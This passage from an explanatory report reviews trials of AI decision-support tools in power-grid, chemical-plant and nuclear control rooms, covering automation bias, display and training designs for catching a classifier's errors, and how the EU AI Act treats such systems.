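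ACAT often recommended load shedding (disconnecting customers), which is an operator's last resort, but the engineer resolved all seven scenarios without disconnecting anyone. ACAT never suggested common remedies such as switching a line or starting an idle power station. It also identified places by bus number, whereas operators know them by substation name, so the engineer had to translate each recommendation before using it. The engineer reported that interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than solving the problem without it, and avoided using it in many scenarios.

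The engineer took longer with ACAT in four scenarios and less time in three, one of which they solved from memory. The average difference was not statistically significant, and the engineer also got faster with practice as the experiment went on.

In one scenario, an engineer dealing with the loss of a transformer found a better solution with ACAT but had to do more work. The engineer took 918 seconds, compared with 468 without the tool, and made extra checks to confirm the recommendation. That is just over 15 minutes, the time that the study's operating manual allows for the most serious violations. However, the engineer changed much less on the grid, and a score that adds up the changes fell from about 369 to 182. Wenskovitch and colleagues count this as a case where ACAT helped, but the engineer had already solved the same scenario once without it, which may explain part of the improvement.

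Evidence on workload was mixed. The time between heartbeats tends to vary less when people are thinking hard. By this measure, the engineer's workload was clearly higher with ACAT in three of the six scenarios with enough data, and clearly lower in one. Results in the other two were less consistent. The engineer reported little difference in workload on the questionnaires.

The operators trusted ACAT less than the written procedures. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 in five of the scenarios, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures. In the first scenario they rated ACAT about as reliable, competent and understandable as the procedures, but those ratings had dropped by the second. They also felt they had not used ACAT long enough to judge how reliable it was.

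This is limited evidence of successful oversight. An expert did reject the software's poor advice, but the advice was poor in the same recognisable way each time. Experiments by Dixon and Skitka suggest that people watch for an error they see constantly but can overlook a rare one. An engineer who resists constant recommendations to shed load might still accept one plausible mistake from a tool that is usually right.

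The engineer also made a mistake of their own. In a scenario with a risk of voltage collapse, they found a remedy in study mode that cleared every violation. On the live simulation, they left out the step of switching a reactor because they were confident that the other steps would be enough, and some violations remained. ACAT was available in that trial, but the engineer apparently did not test the shorter version first.

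### Eight operators at TenneT

Working operators at the Dutch grid company TenneT tried GridOptions, a tool already installed in the company's control room. It predicts up to 24 hours ahead which lines will carry too much power and proposes ways to relieve them, such as changing the connections inside a substation. It gives evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one.

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) studied all eight of the tool's users, who were senior operators. Each did 11 small tasks with the tool. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings near the end, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task, and the average success score was 90 out of 100.

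The operators also completed a questionnaire about AI tools, and their average trust score was 69 out of 100. Most were not very familiar with such tools and were neutral about relying on them, but they thought AI could support their work.

Only three operators took part in the next stage, where they used GridOptions more freely and then rated it. The researchers chose two who had done very well in the first stage and one who had done less well. Their average usability score was 91.7 out of 100, and all three rated their workload at zero. This suggests that the tasks were much easier than a busy shift, when an operator also has to deal with alarms and telephone calls.

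The researchers recorded how these three used the tool and compared it with the 20 steps that the designers expected. The only difference was that operators sometimes skipped the last two steps, in which they would open a drawing of the substation and read off the exact switching actions, because they already knew which actions to take. Skipping these steps is a sensible way for an experienced person to save time, but it removes a good chance to notice if the software has proposed the wrong switch.

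Viebahn and colleagues point out that they never tested a case where the AI offered a poor solution. The score of 90 therefore measures whether operators could navigate GridOptions. They could complete all 11 tasks without considering whether the proposed remedy was good.

### An adviser that became an autopilot

Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, went further and let its software act. The only account is the company's own, *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, written by its communication manager, Steiner. It describes the Optimizer, a program that predicts how much control energy the grid will need and selects the cheapest offers. Control energy is the reserve power that Swissgrid activates when supply and demand differ.

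At first the Optimizer only gave advice, and operators hardly used it. They doubted that a machine could improve on what they had done for decades, and using it took time they did not have. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help raise usage. Between January and May 2025, it turned the Optimizer into an autopilot that activates control energy by itself. According to Steiner, operators "maintain an overview" by regularly checking and categorising the results.

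The account gives no figures on how often the Optimizer makes a poor choice, how often operators overrule it or how quickly they notice a problem. The project team said it aimed to make the usage rate as high as possible. An autopilot achieves this because operators no longer have to choose to use it, but a high usage rate is not evidence that they are checking it well. In the laboratory studies that Onnasch and colleagues combined, people tended to cope worse with a failure when automation had also been choosing the actions, which gives some reason for concern.

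### Trying out a recommendation, checking a label

Some errors by these three grid tools are easier to catch than a classifier's, because the tools recommend or carry out actions, while a classifier only labels what is happening. The PNNL engineer could try a remedy on a copy of the grid and see whether the violation disappeared. TenneT's operators could see how heavily each option would load each line. Swissgrid's operators can presumably see within minutes whether an imbalance is shrinking.

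An operator cannot test the label "attack" this way. They would have to look for other evidence, and might not find out for weeks whether the label was right. So an operator who can reliably reject a bad recommendation might still accept a wrong label.

The practical obstacles apply more directly to classifiers. A label such as "fault at bus 59" would need the same translation as ACAT's recommendations. The PNNL engineer and Swissgrid's operators both didn't use a tool when it took too much time, and operators could likewise ignore a classifier if its labels take longer to check than ordinary alarms. Swissgrid responded to low use by automating more. That may have been reasonable for buying reserve power, where the main benefit is a lower cost, but it would be much riskier if operators were ignoring a classifier because its labels were often wrong.

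### Faster work in a simulated chemical plant

Process plants provide a larger experiment with a tool closer to a classifier. At the Polytechnic University of Turin, 92 people took turns running a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe how the researchers divided them into four groups of 23:

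| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the same colour | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

The AI tool diagnosed a fault, warned of the possible consequences and gave a short list of steps. It compared the instrument readings with those expected when the plant was working normally. For example, if the automatic control was on but too little nitrogen was flowing into a tank, the software inferred a failure and searched for the fault that would explain the reading. It could do this before the ordinary alarm sounded, which gave people in the fourth group a head start.

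All participants faced the same three scenarios, each lasting about a quarter of an hour. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, so they had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a backup and slow a pump while the backup started. In the third, the cooling failed, and they had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms.

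The clearest benefit of the AI tool was speed. Participants' first step after the fault was to switch the affected equipment to manual control. The table gives the average time they took to do this, for 21 people with the tool and 21 without it.

| Scenario | Without the AI tool | With the AI tool | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | 276 s | 107 s | Yes |
| Nitrogen supply fails | 267 s | 63 s | Yes |
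| Cooling fails, many alarms | 190 s | 117 s | No |

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up analysis of 87 of the participants, compared each group with the one before it. In the first two scenarios, people with the AI tool set off fewer alarms and brought the pressure back to normal sooner than people who had only the on-screen procedures. They also had less serious consequences in the second scenario. In the third and hardest scenario, the only significant difference was that people with the AI tool acknowledged more alarms.

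The AI tool did not significantly change the share of people who failed in any of the three scenarios. The study's "overall performance" rating can obscure this because, in the first two scenarios, it mostly measures how quickly a person recovered compared with the others. The tool evidently helped people recover sooner, but there is no good evidence that it prevented failures.

A much simpler change, colouring the alarms by priority, was associated with fewer failures in the hardest scenario. The difference between the first two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but Amazu and colleagues ran about 30 tests on those groups, and one or two would probably be significant by chance. The result therefore needs confirmation. The speed gains from the AI tool are much less likely to be due to chance.

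### Missed suggestions and conflicting instructions

Participants used the AI tool in very different ways. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that several did not notice its suggestion immediately. This fits the reaction times in the first scenario, which varied much more among participants with the tool than among those without it. Others skipped crucial steps while using the tool and so failed to solve the problem.

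Many participants preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI tool only when they realised they were running out of time. People who tried to follow both at once had trouble because the tool gave a shortened version of the procedure, so the steps did not match. Participants sometimes thought the two sets of steps contradicted each other, and then tended to stop using the AI tool.

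Adding a classifier to a control room could create the same difficulty. If the screen shows "fault" while the operator is still following the written procedure's checks for a failed sensor, the operator has to work out whether the two disagree or are just at different stages. In Turin, people resolved the difficulty by going back to what they knew. Doing the same with a classifier would protect an operator from a wrong label, but the operator would also lose the benefit of a correct one.

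The observations from the third scenario suggest that instructions alone have limited effect during an alarm flood. A supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and leave the others, but none managed to. One participant also pressed the emergency shutdown button by mistake when trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

### Did the AI tool leave people less aware of the plant?

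To measure situation awareness, the researchers put questions to participants during each scenario, without stopping the simulation, and scored the spoken answers from 1 to 5. People with the AI tool scored significantly lower overall. However, the questions in Amazu and colleagues' description of the experiment were not the same for everyone:

| When | Question without the AI tool | Question with the AI tool |
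|---|---|---|
| Handling the alarms | Which of two alarms needs checking first, and why? | What is the AI tool about? |
| Planning a response | Why did the alarm sound, and what will you do? | What was the suggestion about, and was it clear what to do and why? |
| After acting | What will change in the system now, and why? | The same question |

The first two rows are not a fair comparison, because one group had to explain the plant and the other the software. The third row is a fair comparison, and people with the AI tool scored significantly lower there too. They had acted sooner but were worse at explaining what would happen next. The people who asked the questions also scored the answers and knew who had the tool, so their expectations may have influenced the scores.

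The most likely reason is that the two groups had done different work. The full procedures begin with troubleshooting, where the operator checks readings to find out what is wrong. The AI tool had already done that, so it listed only the necessary actions. A label such as "fault" would let a grid operator skip the same step, but the operator would then lose a chance to discover that the label is wrong.

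A questionnaire that participants completed after each scenario showed no significant difference in situation awareness. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), which studied 47 people from the same experiment, is inconsistent on this point. Its abstract reports increased situation awareness, but its introduction warns that the tool may reduce awareness and encourage people to rely on the tool too much. A loss of awareness is plausible, and the question that both groups answered supports it, but the evidence is not strong.

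The evidence for lower workload is also mixed. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 people who had the AI tool with 20 who did not. The group with the tool reported significantly less frustration, but the two groups' overall workload ratings were about the same. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and the tool group's were significantly smaller during the critical alarms, by 5% to 9% on average. The tool group's pulse was also lower, but not significantly, and neither skin temperature nor skin conductance differed significantly.

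Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the tool reduced the mental effort of the task. But pupils also respond to brightness, and the two groups saw different displays, although the analysis allowed for each person's pupil size before the alarm. Even if the conclusion is right, less effort can mean that a tool is well designed or that people have stopped thinking about the plant. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because of the lower scores on the third question.

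These papers all draw on one experiment, so their agreement on speed is not independent confirmation. They describe no scenario in which the researchers made the AI tool give bad advice. The closest case is the second scenario, where the software first identified a control valve as the cause, then corrected the diagnosis about ten seconds later when the problem persisted. The researchers did not measure whether participants noticed the change.

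### Nuclear operators and false indicators

A tool from nuclear research is even closer to a classifier. It helps staff decide which written procedure fits when something goes wrong in a plant, which is much like choosing among classes of fault. Abbas and colleagues describe a test of this software by Hsieh and colleagues (2012). The participants were 32 graduate students who had backgrounds similar to those of new operators and had passed a qualification test. With the software, they made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time, and their decisions were 18% more accurate.

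Those gains are substantial, and they came from using a tool that diagnoses instead of recommending an action. But as in Skitka's experiment, the average over all decisions can improve even if people do badly whenever the software is wrong.

One pilot study in the nuclear industry came closer to the problem of oversight by deliberately showing licensed operators false indicators. A pilot is too small to establish how often operators would miss a false reading, but it shows that such a test is possible with professionals. A false indicator also differs from a false label. Operators are trained to compare a gauge with others that measure related quantities, whereas a label already combines many readings and may leave no obvious one to doubt.

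### When accepting everything looks like good work

The trials differ most in who took part and in whether the software gave people anything to catch:

| Tool | Participants | What the software did | Deliberate errors by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAT (PNNL) | 1 research engineer | Recommended actions | None, but much of its ordinary advice was poor |
| GridOptions (TenneT) | 8 senior operators, 3 for usability and workload | Offered several remedies | None |
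| Optimizer (Swissgrid) | Control-room staff in daily work | Activated reserve power | No trial reported |
| Turin plant | 92 people, mostly students; 23 had the AI tool | Diagnosed the fault and listed steps | None described |
| Nuclear procedure software | 32 graduate students | Helped to choose a procedure | None described |

The table omits the nuclear pilot study with false indicators because it falsified the plant information shown to operators, not an AI tool's advice.

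If the classifier makes no mistakes during a trial, the trial can't show whether operators would catch one, and careless supervision can look excellent. Suppose two operators each receive 20 correct labels. One accepts every label immediately, and the other spends two minutes checking each. Both get all 20 right, but the first finishes 40 minutes sooner and reports a lower workload. Both might also give the software a high usability score, since people can find a display clear and convenient whether or not they check what it shows.

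The trust scores do not show whether people trusted the right answers and doubted the wrong ones. The engineer's low ratings and the operators' 69 out of 100 are also not directly comparable. The PNNL and TenneT researchers adapted the same trust questionnaire, but one version asked about a particular tool after each use and the other asked largely about AI tools in general.

If the first Berlin experiment had ended just before the aid made its one wrong diagnosis, the researchers would have had good reason to recommend the aid and would not have seen how many students accepted its mistake.

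## Which displays and working practices help operators catch a classifier's errors?

Researchers often propose control-room displays without testing them on the people who would use them. In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) examined 25 recent studies on situation awareness, trust or explanation, and only 11 of these assessed a design with its users. Much of the evidence on better displays therefore comes from studies in which members of the public guess house prices or incomes. Before adopting a proposal, a company should ask how it would expose a wrong label, whether anyone has seen it work, and how much of the operator's attention it would take.

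### Showing the physics beside the label

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design, in which the screen shows the physical laws and limits that govern a system. The designer works out how the equipment serves the system's purposes and which quantities must balance, then displays them so that a broken constraint is easy to see. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Hilliard and colleagues that does the first part for power grids, linking equipment to the goals it serves.

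The power entering a grid line should equal the power leaving it plus a small loss. Suppose 200 megawatts enter and 197 leave, but an intruder changes the second reading to 120. Two bars drawn side by side would show an 80-megawatt gap. If the voltages and breakers look normal, the likely cause is a bad reading, so an operator could doubt the classifier's "fault" label without knowing how the classifier works.

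This could help people who look at a contradictory reading without taking it in, as some of the Berlin students did. A display that showed the nitrogen flow alongside its normal level would have let them compare the two without relying on memory. Manzey and colleagues did not test such a display, so this benefit is an inference.

The bars would still look normal in a "stealthy" attack, though, and a broken sensor could distort both the bars and the label. The display therefore works best with at least one reading from a separate source, such as the neighbouring company's instruments. Designers could add the bars to the grid diagram that operators already consult, so that operators don't have to watch another window.

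### When an explanation makes wrong advice more convincing

Another proposal is to explain each prediction, for example by listing the measurements that contributed most to the label "fault". In a review of earlier work, *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports that people tend to accept an AI's recommendation more often when it comes with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation is correct. As a result, explanations tend to improve people's accuracy when the AI is right and reduce it when the AI is wrong.

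A likely reason, described in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), is that people given long written explanations often believe the plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic. The paper proposes showing explanations only when a person's trust is low, so that they would mainly prevent people from rejecting good advice. A control room would then need to measure trust from moment to moment, but the Berlin students' trust ratings did not match how carefully they checked.

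Another weakness of explanations for grid labels is that they usually draw on the same readings as the labels. If a failing sensor reports a low voltage, the screen may show "fault" and give low voltage as the reason. This explanation correctly describes how the classifier reached its answer, but it adds no evidence that there is a fault.

Showing evidence that people can check for themselves is more promising. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, cites an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers listed sources. A grid control room display could similarly link the classifier's label to the breaker position or relay record that could contradict it.

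### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed a different approach called evaluative AI. The software may rule out unlikely options, but it doesn't have to recommend one. The person chooses which option to examine and asks for the evidence for and against it. TenneT's GridOptions applies this idea to remedies for overloaded lines, but its trial included no poor solutions, so it didn't test whether operators would reject them.

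Le and colleagues calculated the evidence with a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence for option h = log [P(observation if h is true) / P(observation if h is false)]

A positive weight supports the option and a negative one counts against it. If the observations are independent once the true class is known, their weights can be added. Suppose a breaker has opened and the only possible causes are a fault and an attack. The example below uses invented probabilities and base-10 logarithms.

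| Observation | If a fault | If an attack | Weight for "fault" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage dipped nearby | 90% | 10% | +0.95 |
| Relay recorded no fault current | 5% | 80% | −1.20 |
| Total | | | −0.25 |

The total slightly favours an attack, because these observations are about 1.8 times as likely in an attack as in a fault. But if faults are 100 times as common as attacks, a fault is still about 56 times as likely as an attack. If a screen showed only the weights, operators could easily make the same base-rate mistake that people make with a confusion matrix, so it should also show how common each cause is.

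Le and colleagues tested the approach by asking 302 people to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. The AI's prediction was wrong for half of the houses.

| What people saw | Agreed with a wrong prediction | Disagreed with a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence about it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54% | 41% |
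| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53% | 24% |

People who saw evidence on all three prices accepted far fewer wrong predictions than those who saw a recommendation, and took no longer. They also rejected somewhat more correct ones. If q is the share of predictions that are wrong, and both errors cost the same, the change is worthwhile when

0.206q > 0.066(1 − q)

or when q is above about 24%. The true threshold is probably higher, because a person who rejects a wrong price can still choose the other wrong one.

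Kornowicz (2024) found a less favourable result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. The group that could open evidence for and against had the worst average score of the five groups, behind those with no AI, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. People in that group took 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for those who saw a plain recommendation.

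The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Kornowicz's AI would have been wrong for five of the 20 people in the test set (25%), which is close to the error rate at which the benefits and drawbacks in Le and colleagues' experiment cancel out. The approach therefore looks more suitable for alarms, which are often wrong, than for a classifier's "normal" labels, which are nearly always right.

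Evaluative AI does not protect people when the evidence itself is misleading. The true price of one house was high, but all the evidence favoured a medium price, and everyone who explained their choice in a follow-up experiment had picked medium. Evaluative AI can also take more effort than a simple recommendation, as *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) points out in a clinical case study, and people may prefer the easier option.

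### What can safely stay behind a click?

A display can save attention by showing a short answer and letting people ask for more, which Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020) call demand-driven transparency. But people may not ask when they need to. In Kornowicz's experiment, only 57 of the 91 people who had to click for evidence opened both sides every time, even though they could earn more by being accurate.

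Goodwin and colleagues published 25 guidelines for control-room displays in 2026 that support this layered approach. They recommend showing a summary by default, with details on request, and suiting explanations to the user's knowledge. They also recommend showing uncertainty as a confidence level or a range, and using visual explanations such as bars that show the importance of each input.

Goodwin and colleagues based the guidelines on published research and discussions with AEMO's staff, but did not test them as a set. Some need care when applied to a classifier. For example, people in Kornowicz's pretest did not understand evidence shown as bars, so Kornowicz added written descriptions. A confidence level can also mislead when disturbances are rare, so showing a recent count of past outcomes would be a safer way to follow the guideline on uncertainty.

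The click data suggest that operators should see from the start anything that could reveal a wrong label, such as a breaker position that contradicts it, and that the classifier's raw scores and full list of inputs can appear only after a click.

### One workspace, with tasks instead of alarms

At the French grid company RTE, Marot and colleagues proposed a larger change, called hypervision. Operators would work from a single interface that gathered information from many applications and organised it into tasks. For each task, the interface would show the problem, its priority, the time left to solve it, related events, the people involved, and possible actions with their expected effects. It would also record the decision.

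In one example, an operator starts work at 7:00 with two forecast problems. The one expected at 9:00 has three possible remedies, all of which can wait until it happens. The one expected at 8:30 has a single remedy that must be started in advance, so the operator has only a couple of minutes to decide. A list of tasks could put this decision at the top, whereas a list of alarms would not make its deadline clear.

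Such a workspace might eliminate many of the fourteen window switches the Australian specialist made while investigating one alarm. Goodwin and colleagues also found that operators spent considerable time looking for the right written procedure. One AEMO procedure is about 170 pages long, so the researchers recommend having it open automatically at the relevant step.

Grouping alarms into tasks could also hide a classifier's mistake. If the software files an event under "fault" and puts a suspicious login in another task, the operator may never see the two together. Marot and colleagues want operators to be able to create tasks and change priorities, partly to correct such bias. They also warn that persuasive recommendations could make operators rely too much on the system and lose their expertise, and they suggest starting with routine tasks. They report no trial with operators, so it is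 unknown how much attention grouping would save or how many errors it would hide.

### Five minutes or a day to decide

How much an operator can check depends on the time available. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) drew up three ways of working with an AI after two sessions in which TenneT operators talked through their decisions.

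During an unexpected outage, the operator would limit the AI's search to one region and a few minutes of computing, then choose a plan. With several hours available, the operator and the AI would build a set of plans in steps. The operator might fix the layout of one substation, ask for the best layout of a second, and have the AI rerun its calculations as forecasts changed. A day ahead, they would compare several weather forecasts and look for a plan that worked in more than one.

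Koster and colleagues have not reported a test of this design, and it would need changes for a classifier. The forecasts that TenneT's operators use become more certain as an event approaches, but a label such as "attack" is often least certain when it first appears, and the evidence may take weeks to arrive. In the first minutes, the screen should therefore help the operator find an action that is safe whether the cause is a fault or an attack. Detailed explanations would be more useful afterwards, when engineers and operators review what happened.

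### An AI with a budget of three alarms

Designers can also limit how often software interrupts people. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that rewarded AI agents for running a simulated grid and for warning an operator before failing. The agents controlled part of a standard test grid through 24 scenarios, each lasting up to a week. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day.

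Each agent had an attention budget of at most three units. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered at 1.5 units a day, so an agent with no units left had to wait 16 hours to send another alarm. The invented grid classifier, with about 109 alarms a day, would need units more than 70 times as fast as the budget recovered.

An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. The ideal was 35 minutes, which the organisers thought would give an operator time to study the problem. The alarm also had to name one of three areas. The published scores for individual scenarios fit this rule:

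alarm score = 100 × [1 − ((minutes of warning − 35) / 25)²] × area factor

The area factor was 1 for the right area and 0.67 for a wrong one. Marot and colleagues print the formula without the square, but their results match the squared version. A warning given 45 minutes ahead but for the wrong area scored 100 × 0.84 × 0.67, or 56. An agent that avoided a blackout scored 100, and one that failed without a valid warning scored −200. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

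The winning agent completed 16 of the 24 scenarios and gave a valid warning in five of the eight it failed. In the other three, its last alarm came ten minutes before the blackout, too late to count. The runner-up also completed 16 scenarios and gave valid warnings in four of its eight failures. Judging from the scores, only one of these nine warnings named the right area.

The winner's alarms were also less precise than "five out of eight" suggests. It raised about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over all the scenarios. If each of the five warnings was a single alarm, only about 6% of its alarms came at the right time before a blackout. Some of the others may still have been justified, if the agent raised the alarm and then prevented the failure.

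In a separate test, a simple alarm rule warned successfully in 14 of 24 scenarios for an agent that took no action, but in only 10 for one that actively solved problems. An improved rule raised these figures to 21 and 13. The active agent tended to fail for more complicated reasons, which were harder to predict.

The "operator" in this competition was only a number in the software, so the results do not show how people would respond to the warnings. The organisers chose the attention budget instead of measuring it. Penalising unnecessary alarms during development is sensible, but a strict limit in a working control room could be dangerous. In one scenario, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and then ran out of budget. A company could use a budget to choose a classifier or its threshold and still allow a fourth alarm when one is needed.

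### Practising with an aid that fails

The evidence for training is better, although the studies are small. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students practised on the simulated life-support system used in the later Berlin experiments. The researchers told all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail. During practice, it worked perfectly for one group but missed two of the ten faults for the other, and the researchers made sure that the second group found out.

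All 23 students in the analysis then faced 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

| Error in the test | Only told about failures | Saw missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Seeing the aid miss faults made students much better at noticing the next miss, probably because they checked the readings more often when there was no alarm. They did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier study with the opposite pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the readings more often when there was no alarm.

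Training for a grid classifier should therefore include missed disturbances, false alarms and wrong labels, such as an attack labelled as a fault. Operators should learn the true answer after each case. To introduce the classifier, trainers could show an example of each kind of error and of correct behaviour. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* took this approach with a simulated search for underwater mines.

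*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results are compatible with that conclusion, because 18% of the trained students still overlooked the first missed fault. The students also took the test soon after training, so it is unclear how long the effect would last at a control desk. A company would have to repeat the exercises and measure whether they still worked.

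### Judging first and checking separately

Another practice is to have people judge a case themselves before they see the AI's answer. Le and colleagues describe several versions, including one where people commit to an answer first and another where they wait 30 seconds for the AI's. These methods have reduced reliance on wrong advice, but they take time and can lower trust. Kornowicz cites an experiment in which showing the advice on request or after a delay reduced over-reliance but did not improve overall performance. In studies of radiologists, those who judged first used the AI's advice less, even though it was more accurate than they were.

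A 30-second delay on all 109 of the classifier's daily alarms would total about 55 minutes a day, compared with about nine minutes if it applied only to the 18 or so that pass the stricter threshold. The screen could show the location and readings at once but hold back the classifier's label, "fault" or "attack", until the operator had chosen one or 30 seconds had passed. Nothing should delay the ordinary alarms. This version is untested, and a company should try it in a simulator first because even half a minute matters in some emergencies.

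A second person could also check the label, but pairs in Skitka's experiments made as many errors as people working alone. Suppose each person has a 43% chance of accepting a wrong diagnosis, as in the first Berlin experiment. Both would accept it 18% of the time if their errors were independent, but 43% of the time if the second person always followed the first. Their errors would be more independent if the second person saw the readings but not the label or the first person's opinion. This takes two people's time, so it makes most sense for rare decisions with serious consequences, such as cutting a substation's data links.

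### Who may switch the classifier off?

Sometimes the best response to a failing classifier is to stop using it. The operator on shift should be able to remove its labels immediately, without first persuading an engineer that something is wrong. An operator who needs an engineer's agreement during an emergency may leave a misleading label on the screen.

Control rooms also need a procedure for switching software off and on, as two incidents in 2003 showed. An analyst at MISO forgot to turn the estimator's trigger back on, and a server restart at FirstEnergy failed.

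A sensible procedure would name one person on each shift who can switch the classifier off and one engineer who must respond. The screen would show "off", the time and the person responsible, and would display a reminder at every shift change. Before anyone switched the classifier back on, the engineer would replay recorded events and the operator would confirm that the right labels appeared. These steps are based on what went wrong in 2003, but they have not been tested with a classifier.

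### Redesigning the three panels

The live prediction is the only one of the dashboard's three original panels that belongs in the operator's permanent view, and it needs changes. In the table, "tested" means at least one experiment found a benefit, usually in another kind of task and without professional operators. "Inferred" means the choice follows from related evidence or arithmetic.

| Element | Where it goes | Evidence |
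|---|---|---|
| Label for events that pass a strict threshold | Stays with the operator | Tested |
| "Fault or attack" when both are plausible | Stays with the operator | Tested |
| Substation name, beside the ordinary alarm | Added | Inferred |
| Recent record, such as "8 of the last 18 were real" | Added | Inferred |
| Key readings drawn against their normal limits | Added | Inferred |
| Strongest evidence against the label | Added | Tested, with mixed results |
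| Relevant step of the written procedure | Added | Untested |
| Age of the data, result of the last self-test, and "off" | Added | Inferred |
| Raw scores and full explanation | Behind a click | Inferred |
| Confusion matrix | Moves to the engineers | Inferred |
| Class distributions, with daily alarm counts | Moves to the engineers | Inferred |
| Weaker warnings | Moves to the engineers for review | Untested |

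Suppose the line between two substations, Northfield and Ashby, disconnects. Beside the usual breaker alarm, the operator sees "Fault or attack, Northfield–Ashby. 8 of the last 18 such alarms were real." Below that, the screen shows that the voltage dipped but the relay recorded no fault current. The readings are three seconds old. The operator has reason to doubt that this is a simple fault and can call the security team before sending a crew or reconnecting the line. If the relay record is missing, the screen should show that, because "no record" and "no fault current" support different conclusions.

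If each check takes two minutes, an engineer would spend 36 minutes a day on the 18 alarms and about three hours a day on the 91 weaker warnings. Those warnings would include most of the disturbances that the stricter threshold misses. A company without time to check them all could check a random sample to estimate how many disturbances they contain, but it would have to rely on its ordinary alarms to catch disturbances in the unchecked warnings.

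## What do the rules require, and how could a control room test its human oversight?

The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to make sure people can oversee their AI "effectively". The requirement covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk because they could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The Act's article on human oversight sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. A grid company therefore has to find out whether the Act covers its classifier, and then decide for itself what evidence would show that the oversight works. A trial can show whether an operator would catch an error only if it includes planted errors.

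### Two nearly identical examples

AI used in electricity supply is high-risk if its provider, the firm that develops it, intends it to be a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined that term in July 2026. It now covers software whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The definition excludes software used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety.

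The European Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, they would limit the category to companies that a member state has identified as critical entities under a separate directive. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives these examples for electricity:

| What the AI does | High-risk in the draft? |
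|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for the operator to check | No |
| Warns the control centre of an impending outage | No |
| Looks for cyber threats on communication networks, separately from the systems that control the grid | No |

A classifier that labels the grid "insecure" fits both of the first two rows, because it supports a decision about stability and the operator is supposed to check it. The general part of the draft suggests that this classifier is high-risk. According to the summary in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. A classifier that uses voltage readings to label an event an "attack" is also hard to place, because the last row covers only tools that work separately from the grid's control systems.

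The Commission leaves out outage warnings mainly because they lack a direct safety function. A warning is one of several precautions, and the safe operation of the grid does not depend on it. The Commission adds that a wrong warning does not cause an outage, but this applies to false alarms, not misses. Under the new definition, a component also qualifies if its failure endangers people, which could happen if an operator clears a voltage alarm because the classifier shows "normal".

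If the final guidelines keep the second row, a provider could keep its classifier out of the high-risk category by stating that an operator checks the output. The Act would then not require anyone to make sure that the operator can check it. The Florence School of Regulation expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026, but they will not be legally binding. Until a court or regulator settles the point, a cautious company would treat a classifier as high-risk if a wrong label could lead an operator to leave the grid in a dangerous state.

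Some engineers read the Act more broadly than it is written. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) take it to require human oversight for AI on power grids in general, including the assistant for grid studies they are building at RTE.

### Who has to do what

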